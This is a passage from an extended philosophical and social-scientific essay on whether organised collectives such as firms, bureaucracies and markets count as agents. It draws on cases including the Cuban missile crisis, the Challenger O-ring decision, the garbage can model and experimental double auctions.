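A contract theorist still has to explain why these contracts stay together after almost everyone who signed them has left. The usual answer is that the law lets the parties contract with the company itself, so a lender doesn't have to sign a new loan whenever a shareholder sells. That explains why the fiction is useful, but it also means the parties can't easily do without it.

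### Can social science do without the firm's aims?

List's case for realism rests on two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

So we are provisionally justified in believing that those collectives are agents. List draws a comparison with physicists, who believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. The justification is provisional because a better theory may come along. He thinks a group can be an agent even if its members quarrel, as long as an observer still needs to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does overall.

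Deborah Tollefsen's interpretivist argument doesn't need the second premise. She argues that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one, and that we successfully interpret many organisations this way, so they are agents. She doesn't have to argue from a useful description to a real property, but she does have to accept the lucky analyst's account of the firm for as long as his predictions are correct.

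Both arguments depend on how much the ascriptions explain. Roth doubts that any social theory is compelling enough to support a conclusion that many people find so hard to believe. The theory of electromagnetism has no serious rival in physics, but social theories that treat groups as agents compete with many that mention only individuals. One of these is Jensen and Meckling's, which competes directly with the theory of the profit-maximising firm that List cites. They complained that the standard theory treats the firm as a black box and is really a theory of markets.

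The philosopher Lars Moen goes further and denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict and explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit don't fully appreciate that members act strategically towards one another. In the contract case, for example, the court's verdict under premise voting depends on whether Judge 1 votes sincerely. To predict that, we need to know what the judge wants and what he expects his colleagues to do, which we can't learn from studying the court's own beliefs and aims.

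Knowing about individuals is of little use for some other predictions. Suppose fuel prices double and an analyst expects an airline to drop its least profitable long route. She doesn't know who sits on the planning committee, and she would probably make the same forecast if half its members resigned tomorrow. A full account of the committee's conversations would explain how the airline reached the decision, but it wouldn't tell her that a different committee would have reached it too. Talk of the airline's aims captures that fact, which is a better defence of the first premise than brevity. It doesn't quite establish that such talk is indispensable, because an individualist can say that the airline's rules and incentives would lead almost any managers to the same choice.

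A description can be useful even if it is false. Sailors can find their position correctly by treating the stars as fixed to a great sphere that turns around the earth. Nobody infers from this that the sphere exists, because astronomers can explain the method's success without it. List's second premise allows for this, since it covers only what we can't do without, so his argument depends almost entirely on the first premise.

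Even a successful argument of this kind may not show that a company is an agent. Botting argues in *Collectives as Theoretical Entities* that groups have as good a claim as individuals to be real, provided that we can manipulate them, but that a group can't be an agent in its own right. People can split a company, merge it or cut off its credit and observe the results, but they can also manipulate a river system by damming it, and a river system has no aims.

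### Where does the first decision come from?

Pettit says that people turn themselves into a group agent by "collectivising reason", which means adopting procedures that keep the group's views consistent. Townsend asks who adopts them. If the group does, it can act before it is an agent, and the account is circular.

Inconsistent majorities may seem to matter only to people who already form a single body. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers about showing Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The majorities can't all have their way, but nobody is being irrational, since a different pair of viewers makes up each one. If the viewers bought the station, however, the inconsistency would be a problem for them.

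Pettit avoids this circularity by appealing to joint intention. Each of the new owners intends that they run the station together and intends to do his part, and does so because he believes the others intend the same. All of this is common knowledge among them. These are attitudes of individuals, and they are enough to give each owner a reason to care whether the schedule is possible. Townsend grants that this explains the pressure to be consistent. But he thinks the account becomes circular again when it has to explain what responds to that pressure, because the response looks like an act of the group.

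Three owners need not already form a group agent to agree on a voting rule. They can act jointly, as strangers on a beach do when they form a human chain. Once the rule is in force, its results can count as the station's decisions. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it also helps Ludwig. He will say that if the owners' joint acts can create the procedures, further joint acts can run them, and a new agent never has to appear. Townsend himself tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person depends partly on whether others recognise it as one. That fits companies fairly well, since a firm that no bank, court or customer would deal with couldn't do much.

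Pettit could instead rely on the practical argument that people with a shared goal need consistent group judgments to reach it. The owners can't broadcast a schedule that contradicts itself, whichever theories social scientists accept. But Roth points out that Pettit would then have to explain why it is rational for an owner to carry out a group decision she thinks is wrong. People can also be mistaken about what they are doing together, so their need to treat the group's views as one set doesn't by itself prove that the group has a mind that holds those views.

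### A challenge from the study of children and chimpanzees

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that science already has an account of group behaviour that mentions only individuals. It comes from the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compared young children with chimpanzees. Wild chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, but he thinks each is trying to catch the prey for itself, because afterwards each tries to grab the whole carcass and the strongest usually gets the most. Experiments that gave children and chimpanzees the same collaborative tasks suggest that humans can form a common goal and that chimpanzees don't.

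Tomasello proposes that this ability arose in two steps. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they learned to form joint goals with partners they knew and came to share standards for what each role required. About 150,000 years ago, groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, so people came to rely on conventions that each member could expect the others to know. Spiegel sees all this as synchronisation among individuals, with words like "we" serving only as convenient abbreviations.

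She replies to List and Pettit that if it is simpler to describe a group as one agent, this shows only that the description is practical. When majority voting runs into the discursive dilemma, one could conclude that the members had failed to form a group view, or look for a better voting rule. She argues that saying the group must have a mind of its own instead assumes what is in dispute. She also rejects their argument from responsibility, because a fine on a company always falls on people, some of whom had nothing to do with the offence.

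Spiegel's point about the dilemma is fair against anyone who treats the theorem as proof that group minds exist. The developmental evidence supports her case less. It concerns the origins of joint action and shared norms, which List and Pettit also need, because group agents are made up of people who can cooperate. Children who share a goal lack the formal organization of a company, and Tomasello's two steps end long before anyone founded one. Spiegel claims only that one could in principle replace all talk of groups with complex descriptions of individuals, and she says that doing so requires more research.

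She compares group agents with the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than statistical mechanics but reduce to it entirely. The comparison may help her opponents, because the temperature of a gas depends wholly on how its molecules move, and few physicists would say that gases therefore have no temperature. A company's aims could likewise depend wholly on what people do and still be real. Ruling that out requires an argument like Searle's, that only a creature with a brain can have aims.

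### Do groups choose as one person would?

Economists have tested whether groups make the choices that the model of a rational, self-interested agent predicts, though mostly with groups far simpler than firms. Their results are relevant to List's remark that a firm may fit this model better than any person does.

One test uses household spending. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, and the buyer is given just enough money to leave her as well off as before. Her purchases of tea will change by some amount. If one stable set of preferences governs the whole budget, then raising the price of tea by the same sum instead, again with compensation, must change her purchases of coffee by that same amount. The same holds for any pair of goods. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry.

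Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori, in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), tested for this symmetry in Canadian surveys of household spending. Data on people living alone were consistent with it, but data on couples were not. They then tried a weaker theory, in which the two partners have different preferences and somehow reach an outcome in which neither could do better without the other doing worse. A change in prices can then affect what they buy by shifting the balance of power between them. One number is enough to describe that balance between two people, so any departures from symmetry must follow a single pattern. The table of compensated price effects must equal a symmetric table plus one of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The couples' data did not contradict this.

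The result is a problem for anyone who infers a single agent from sensible behaviour, because these couples may have been using their money efficiently without a single set of preferences guiding their choices. But it does little to weaken List's account. A couple usually has no charter, approved budget or procedure for turning two people's aims into one, so his account gives no reason to expect it to behave as one agent.

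Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed laboratory evidence in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012). Experimenters typically give the same task to individuals and to small groups who talk before making one choice. Overall, the groups came closer to the predictions of game theory and were less affected by biases, limits on reasoning and concern for others.

Several experiments show the pattern. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically committed woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Charness, Karni and Levin found that people made this mistake less often when they could consult others, and that groups of three did much better than pairs. Kocher and Sutter used a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest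 to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick more than 67, and if nobody does, nobody should pick more than 44, and so on down to zero. Groups started no closer to zero than individuals, but they learned faster and earned more when they played against individuals. Bornstein and Yaniv had one side propose how to divide some money, and neither side got any if the other refused. Groups offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less.

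The findings on selfishness have exceptions. When Cason and Mui let pairs decide how much money to give away, the more generous partner tended to have more influence on the decision.

These findings partly support List's comparison, but they don't show that the groups were agents. One person who sees the answer to a puzzle can explain it to the others, and that accounts for much of the groups' advantage. The groups were also small, had usually existed for less than an hour and mostly faced one kind of problem. An agent also has to give consistent answers to different questions that come up over months or years, and these experiments hardly test that.

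Actual companies fit the comparison less well. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and general retail chains charge nearly the same prices in all their branches, although customers and local competition differ widely between them. They estimated that the chains could earn more by varying their prices. A chain may pursue profit more single-mindedly than any of its employees and still be bad at maximising it. To explain why it forgoes the extra profit, one has to look at how its managers set prices and how hard it would be for them to change that routine.

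## How does a bureaucracy act when nobody decides the whole?

A retail chain can keep the same pricing routine for years while the people who apply it come and go. The German sociologist Max Weber described what makes this possible in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. In his model of bureaucracy, written rules divide the work among offices, each with fixed duties, limited powers and a higher office that supervises it. Officials qualify for their posts through training, draw a salary and own neither the post nor the equipment. They do their business in writing and keep the records.

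Suppose a tax clerk retires with a disputed assessment on her desk. Her successor opens the file, finds the taxpayer's objection and the deadline for a reply, and takes the next step. He doesn't have to meet her, and neither of them has to know what the tax pays for. The file contains what the office knows about the case, and the rules of the post prescribe what its holder does next.

Weber thought such administration was faster, more precise and more predictable than government by part-time notables or a ruler's favourites. He also saw that it could weaken the person nominally in charge. A new minister depends on officials who know the files far better than he does, and Weber compared him to an amateur facing experts. The minister has the authority to decide the whole but doesn't know enough to do so, and each official knows only a part.

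### Premises, routines and unsettled conflicts

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the American political scientist Herbert Simon explained how decisions in separate offices can still fit together. He treated a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises. Some premises concern values, such as what to aim for, and others concern facts, such as what an action will cost. An organisation supplies many of these premises through orders, training, reports and members' loyalty to their unit, but it usually leaves members to draw the conclusions.

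A loan officer decides whether a family gets a mortgage, but she applies a limit on lending relative to income that head office set, relies on a credit history from an agency, and checks payslips the way she was trained to. If head office lowers the limit, hundreds of officers will turn down applicants they would have accepted before, although nobody at head office has heard of any of those applicants.

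Simon thought people needed help from organizations because nobody can examine every option or foresee every consequence. He wrote that "organization permits the individual to approach reasonably near to objective rationality" (quoted in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond, 1992). Habits and routines help by freeing attention for whatever is new in a situation.

This works most smoothly when the premises agree. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March considered firms whose premises conflict. The sales department wants full shelves, while the finance department wants little money tied up in stock. They argued that firms seldom settle such conflicts. Each department works to its own target, and managers accept results that are good enough on each. When the firm misses a target, managers attend to that one. They build up stock when sales are poor,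 then run it down when storage costs alarm the finance department. Cyert and March called this sequential attention to goals. They used the term quasi-resolution of conflict for the way departments keep working together without settling their differences.

List and Pettit's political party got into trouble when it faced a question about spending that depended on its earlier votes on both tax and defence. A firm that attends to one goal at a time may put off facing such a question for years.

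Managers in these firms look for new methods mainly when something has gone wrong, and they look first near the symptom and what they already do. The rest of the time they follow routines, which can be exact. In a department store that Cyert and March studied, a buyer pricing standard goods divided the cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. This rule included no estimate of what customers would pay. A computer program built from the store's rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny.

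### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy discussed the response for a week with a committee of advisers known as ExCom. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and six days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

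*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) analysed the American response to the crisis with three models, which Allison developed further in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. The rational-actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. The organisational model treats a government's actions as the output of large agencies that follow established procedures. The bargaining model treats them as the result of a contest among officials with different interests and unequal power.

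The models differ on why the Americans found the missiles when they did. Ten days passed between the decision to send a plane over western Cuba and the successful flight, whereas a single actor alert to threats would have looked as soon as it had good reason to. A CIA agent had seen what looked like a strategic missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. Officials in Florida needed about two weeks to check Cuban refugees' many stories. The Air Force and the CIA then disputed whose pilots should fly, and Air Force pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. The bargaining model focuses on John McCone, the CIA's director, who had told Kennedy in August that he suspected missiles. He then left for his honeymoon, and no equally powerful official pressed the suspicion in Washington.

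On the rational-actor model, Kennedy chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an attack and left Khrushchev to make the next move. But most of ExCom, including Kennedy, had at first preferred a small air strike on the missile sites. The organisational model explains why they gave it up. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba and listed targets that included airports and storage depots. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that only extensive bombing would be sure to destroy them. In the second week, a closer look showed that moving a missile took six days, and the small strike became an option again. On the bargaining model, it also mattered who supported the blockade. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara backed it, and the president's brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl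 Harbor.

A third episode concerns the position of the blockade. According to the published accounts, the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Kennedy overruled the Navy and ordered the change. Allison doubted that the Navy had obeyed. He used the place where an American destroyer boarded a freighter on 26 October, and the time it had spent trailing her, to work out that the destroyer had started from the original line, 500 miles from Cuba. He inferred that the Navy had a plan for a blockade and carried it out. A quarrel between McNamara and the Navy's chief, Admiral George Anderson, over how to run the operation fits the bargaining model better.

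Naval records support part of this. *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, from the Navy Department Library, reports that Soviet merchant ships were still stopping at a 500-mile line on 31 October. That suggests the line had not moved, but the Navy disobeyed Kennedy only if he had ordered it to move the line.

Later evidence did more damage to another well-known example, early accounts that Kennedy had ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis and the bureaucracy had done nothing. In his memorandum of August 1962, Kennedy only asked what could be done to get them out. As the U.S. Naval Institute (1987) recounted, he settled the crisis by publicly accepting an offer that required only an end to the blockade and a promise not to invade Cuba, but privately he also had the missiles in Turkey removed. He told only a few of his advisers about that part of the bargain, so it is hard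 to explain as the outcome of a contest within the full committee.

Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the revision still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

### Do simple rules make for simple behaviour?

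Bendor and Hammond think Allison didn't test the rational-actor model fairly, because his version largely ignores uncertainty and an opponent's possible moves. In their small game, the United States can inspect Cuba intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or not. Intensive inspection is worth 1 to the Americans if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, because they have wasted the effort. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. The Soviets want to install missiles only if the inspection is casual.

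Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would have done better to choose differently, so in the only equilibrium both are unpredictable. If the Soviets install missiles with probability p, intensive inspection is worth 2p − 1 to the Americans on average, and casual inspection is worth 2 − 3p. These are equal when p is three-fifths, and the Americans then have no reason to prefer either. So missiles could take a perfectly rational government by surprise even if its agencies worked flawlessly.

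One objection to the organisational model is that predictable rules need not lead to predictable behaviour. For example, repeatedly applying the rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 3.7" to 0.4 gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and so on, without settling down. Many agencies follow similar rules, in which this year's decision depends on last year's. Chess has only a few rules for moving the pieces, but nobody could play through all its possible games.

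An organisation can also be more capable than its members. It can give parts of a problem to different people at once and make up for unreliable parts by duplicating them. During the development of the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work independently on one key component. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four teams that each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%.

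Bendor and Hammond suggest that Simon saw routines as a help because he compared organisations with isolated people of limited ability, while Allison saw them as an obstacle because he seems to have compared organisations with a perfectly rational actor. But Kennedy could not have had photographs or a blockade without routines.

The bargaining model faces a more basic question, which is why a president would have to bargain with senior officials he appoints and can dismiss. He may have to if they have allies in Congress. They may also know things that he doesn't, but that gives them more reason to manipulate him quietly than to bargain openly. Bendor and Hammond find little sign of vote-trading or coalition-building in ExCom, whose members may have shared a goal and disagreed about how to reach it. They also complain that the organisational and bargaining models overlap. For example, the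 quarrel over who should fly the U-2 was partly about procedure and partly about bureaucratic territory.

These criticisms leave the account of the air strike largely intact. Kennedy made the decision, but planners applying a manual had removed the option he first preferred.

### Decisions that solve nothing

In all three of Allison's models, people try to deal with the problem in front of them. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen described organisations where decisions are only loosely connected to problems. They had universities in mind, where goals are vague, members don't fully understand how the place works, and people drift in and out of decisions, but they added that every organisation is partly like this some of the time.

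Their theory has four streams, which flow more or less independently:

- Problems are anything that people inside or outside the organisation want dealt with, from pay to personal frustrations.
- Solutions are somebody's product, and may exist before anyone has a use for them. A computer salesman, for instance, has an answer and needs a question.
- Participants come and go as other demands on their time allow.
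- Choice opportunities are occasions that call for a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill.

An occasion for making a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. When a department meets to appoint a lecturer, for example, one person may bring up teaching loads and another an old quarrel about the curriculum. What the appointment is about then depends partly on who had time to attend.

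Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten participants over twenty periods. In each period, every participant works on one choice and every problem is attached to one, in both cases the available choice that seems closest to completion. The program adds up the participants' energies and multiplies the total by 0.6 to allow for the limited supply of solutions, which gives the effective energy. The organisation makes a choice once the effective energy spent on it meets the needs of all the problems attached to it. Together, the ten participants supply 3.3 units of effective energy per period, enough for three problems under a light load but only one under a heavy load.

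The simulated organisations made choices by resolution, oversight or flight. Resolution meant that participants worked on a choice until they had solved its problems. Oversight meant that they made a new choice quickly, before any problems had become attached to it. Flight meant that the problems moved to a more attractive choice, after which participants could make the original one, although it no longer solved anything.

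The simulation covered 81 types of organisation, each with four combinations of arrival times. On average, nine of the ten choices had been made by the end, but 12.3 of the twenty problems remained unsolved. The table shows what share of the completed choices resolved problems, depending on the workload and on which problems could attach to which choices.

| Load | Any problem, any choice | Important problems reach more choices | Each problem has one choice | All |
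|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |

Problems and participants tended to move together from choice to choice, so the same people kept facing the same problems and made little progress on them. Important problems were more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, but important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems. In organisations with some form of hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. In one design, any problem could attach to any choice, but each choice had a single decision-maker. Organisations with this design made virtually every decision but solved virtually no problems.

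Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its agents move in lockstep, although the theory describes participation as fluid. This is partly because agents who may all work on any choice, and who each pick the one closest to completion, tend to pick the same one. Solutions appear in the program only as the number 0.6, so it doesn't model solutions looking for problems. Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the verbal theory are incompatible, and that later work had made many of the original problems worse.

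Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that their proposals for rescuing the theory were alien to its spirit and closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to work on the limits of explaining politics by means and ends. This defends the theory's purpose but doesn't make the simulation's percentages good evidence about universities. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, gave the theory more direct support. They rebuilt the model with all four streams as separate agents and reproduced several of the original's properties. The idea that organisations can make many decisions while solving few problems therefore doesn't depend entirely on the 1972 program, though a simulation can show only that this is possible.

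### From a landmark to a position

The navigation team of the USS Palau is nearly the opposite case, because its members' separate tasks fit together closely. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins traced how information passed between people and instruments until it became a position on the chart.

First, a sailor turns a telescopic sight until its hairline falls on a landmark, such as a lighthouse. The ship's gyrocompass keeps a compass card under the hairline lined up with true north, so he can read the bearing directly, say 045 degrees. The recorder passes the number to the plotter, who sets the arm of a protractor to 045, slides it until its edge passes through the lighthouse on the chart, and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. If this line and those from the other two bearings form a large triangle, at least one of the bearings is probably wrong, and the plotter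 can ask for it again.

He then projects where the ship will be at the next sighting. The usual three-minute interval makes this easy. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so the navigator only has to drop two zeros from the yards covered between fixes to get the speed in knots. A ship that covers 1,000 yards is making ten knots. The plotter uses the projected position to choose the next landmarks, and the recorder passes them to the sailors at the sights.

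Nobody on the bridge does any trigonometry. The instruments reduce it to lining things up, reading numbers and drawing lines, and the chart contains the work of surveyors the crew never met. Hutchins concluded that the team has cognitive abilities that differ from those of any member. An individualist can point out that the plotter knows the ship's position once he has drawn the lines, but Hutchins's claim is mainly about how he comes to know it, which involves several people and a good deal of equipment.

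### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying shuttles when its engineers knew the seals were getting damaged.

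The designers hadn't expected any damage to the rings. But on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned away about a twentieth of an inch of a primary ring. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, ran tests suggesting that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, and there was a backup if it failed. They recorded the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

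Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over several years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence for the next review. In 1985, gas got past a primary ring after a cold night in January, and on a flight in April a primary ring failed and its backup was damaged. The engineers found explanations that let them treat these cases as tolerable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Senior managers saw little of it, because problems that engineers had classed as acceptable took up less and less space in the reports they received.

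The evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying if the seals were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Nobody that evening put together the figures from all the earlier flights. The presidential commission on the accident later did, and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 65°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

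On that last night, the engineers had stated their objection and identifiable managers had overruled it, so it is hard to say that nobody chose the risk. Vaughan's argument is stronger for the years before. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Those rules called for numerical evidence, which the engineers couldn't fully supply, and years of official decisions had already classed damaged seals as tolerable. Her findings don't settle whether anyone is less to blame.

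### When routines keep a goal in place

In all these organisations, files serve as memory, and reporting rules determine what people attend to. People who take over a role inherit its aims, much as a person's intention carries a plan from one day to the next. The results differ because only some of these organisations check whether the routine still serves its purpose.

The Palau's crew had such a check every three minutes. A mistaken bearing usually gave a large triangle, and the crew couldn't make it smaller by deciding that large triangles were acceptable. NASA's engineers also compared results with a standard after every flight, but they revised the standard to allow the damage they found. NASA pursued one goal quite steadily, to keep launching. Its safety goal remained in the documents while NASA accepted more and more damage.

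Routines are likely to keep a goal stable if someone has the job of comparing results with a standard that the results can't easily change, and has the power to alter the routine. The firms Cyert and March describe do this for one target at a time. The universities Cohen and colleagues describe often don't do it at all, because a problem may have moved elsewhere by the time anyone makes the choice that was meant to solve it. The universities still produce appointments, budgets and contracts, and last year's output may predict this year's quite well.

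Predictable output is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A better test is whether an organization finds another way to do the job when its usual routine stops working. When the gyrocompass failed, the Palau's crew found another way to work out the ship's position. An office that keeps collecting a form years after anyone last used it is more like Pettit's sunflower, which can only turn with the light.

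## Is a market an agent?

The Palau's navigators and NASA's engineers had superiors who could, at least formally, change what they did. Nobody has that power over the world's tin users, yet they adjust to a shortage quickly and without meeting to discuss it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) used the example of tin to explain how they do this.

Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price of tin rises. A cannery responds by plating its cans more thinly, and a brewer switches to glass bottles. The brewer's orders push up the price of glass, so other people start to save glass. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. In Hayek's words, "the whole acts as one market", because each person sees only a small part of the economy but these parts overlap enough for the effects to spread.

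Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns passing local circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a steamer leaving half empty. Officials lose these details when they combine them into statistics, so people on the spot have to make the decisions. Those people don't know what is happening elsewhere, but they learn the little they need from prices. Hayek pointed out that even one person running a small economy would give each resource a number for its importance to the plan, and adjust to those numbers without rethinking everything. Prices let thousands of strangers adjust to one another in the same way. Hayek thought a single mind with all the information might have reached the same result, though he considered such a mind only just conceivable.

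The price of tin follows the scarcity of tin and changes what people do, so it could reasonably count as a state that represents the world. A state that sets the market's goal is harder to find. The cannery wants to sell food and the brewer wants to sell beer, but those goals are their own. Hayek described the economic problem as one of serving ends whose importance only the individuals know, which implies that the market has no ends of its own. Anyone who thinks the market is an agent has to find a goal that belongs to the market as a whole.

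### Trading in a classroom

Hayek offered no measurements. Smith (1962) describes classroom markets he ran from 1955 onwards in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. He wanted to see whether a few badly informed traders would reach the price that theory predicts.

In his first test, each buyer got a card with the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card with the least she could accept. The limits on both sets of cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Nobody saw anyone else's card. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers could trade within their limits, so theory predicts six sales at $2.00. Traders raised their hands and called out offers, which anyone on the other side could accept. This is called a double auction, because buyers and sellers both make offers. Each round lasted five to ten minutes, and then everyone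 began again with the same card. No money changed hands, but he told traders to think of the gap between their limit and the price as profit.

Prices in that test stayed between $1.70 and $2.25, and only one of the five rounds included a purchase by a buyer with a limit below $2.00. The table shows average prices in this test and four others.

| Test | Predicted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
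|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 |
| 6A | $10.75 | $5.29 | $7.17 | $9.06 | $10.90 |
| 7 | $3.40 | $2.12 | $2.91 | $3.23 | $3.32 |
| 4A | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.37 | $3.32 | $3.32 |
| 8A | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.20 | $2.12 | $2.12 |

Tests 4 and 8 were the exceptions. In test 4 every seller had the same minimum, $3.10, so a seller who accepted the predicted price made no profit, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it. In test 8 only the sellers could call out offers, as in a shop, and the price fell below the prediction and stayed there.

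Smith kept the cards the same from round to round, which gave traders time to learn. Conditions in real markets seldom stay the same. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) let supply and demand change at random and found that the double auction came closer to the prediction when there was a lot to gain from trading.

### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students had some idea of what they were doing, but how much did that contribute? Gary Becker asked a similar question about shoppers in 1962. In a survey of models like Becker's, Ladley describes the answer as a market creating rationality at the level of the system. If people with $12 each divide it at random between coffee and other things, they spend an average of $6 on coffee, which buys six cups at $1 or three at $2. They buy less when the price rises, as textbook economics predicts, even though none of them pays attention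 to the price.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, extended this to the double auction. They compared markets of twelve business students with markets of twelve computer programs. The programs submitted random prices and had no memory. The only restriction was that a buyer could not bid above its limit and a seller could not offer below its cost. This restriction was enough to bring the programs' efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders obtain, close to 100%.

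Smith's first test helps explain this. If the six buyers with the highest limits trade with the six sellers with the lowest, their gains total $7.50. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 makes many random bids that some seller will take, so he is likely to get a unit. Mistakes tend to happen near the margin, where they cost little. If a buyer with a limit of $1.75 gets a unit instead of the buyer with a limit of $2.00, the group loses 25 cents and efficiency is still about 97%.

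Efficiency is easier to achieve than the right price, though. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be well off the predicted one when supply and demand are not mirror images. In a market like Smith's fourth, but with costs of $1 for every seller, limits of $2 for every buyer, and more sellers than buyers, competition should bring the price down to $1. Random sellers can't go below $1 and random buyers can't go above $2, so deals are scattered between the two and the average must be too high. In the symmetrical markets that had impressed people, errors above and below the predicted price cancel out.

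Cliff and Bruten's own programs also started with random quotes, but they learned, using rules that Cliff (2008) gives in *Market-Based Systems*. A seller raises its profit margin if somebody has just traded at or above its price, and lowers it if it has not yet sold and others are selling for less. Buyers do the reverse. These programs came much closer to the human results. In trials at IBM in 2001, according to Cliff, programs of this kind earned on average 103% of their theoretical profit, while the people trading against them earned 88%.

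Other work has narrowed the original finding further. In Gode and Sunder's auctions, every sale cancelled all the standing offers and everybody drew new ones. When LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008) dropped that rule in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, the limits on bids were no longer enough to make trading efficient. Random traders' prices settle within a round partly because the keenest traders deal first and leave, so that only traders with limits near the predicted price remain. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) kept replacing the traders who had left, and prices still converged among humans but not among programs.

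The rules of an auction can produce much of the efficiency that one might credit to clever traders, but not all of it. Sunder (2023) reaches roughly this conclusion in *The importance of structural rationality*, finding that some market outcomes hold whatever the traders are like and others depend on their intelligence. The random programs are a warning against inferring agency from efficiency. A dozen of them obtained nearly all the available gains, and it would be strange to conclude that together they wanted to be efficient.

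### The best candidate for a goal

One result in economics seems to give markets a goal. In 1960 the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium, in which prices have adjusted until supply equals demand for every good, maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utility. Utility here is a number for how well a person's wants are satisfied. If the result applied to real markets, one could predict what a market will do by working out what a single planner trying to maximise that sum would do. This sounds like Dennett's intentional stance.

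It needs several assumptions:

- Nobody is big enough to influence prices, so everyone takes them as given.
- There is a market for everything people care about, including goods delivered in future and insurance against every risk.
- Nobody's consumption or production helps or harms others except through prices. A factory that dirties a river breaks this condition.
- People always want more, and extra amounts of a good add less and less to their utility.

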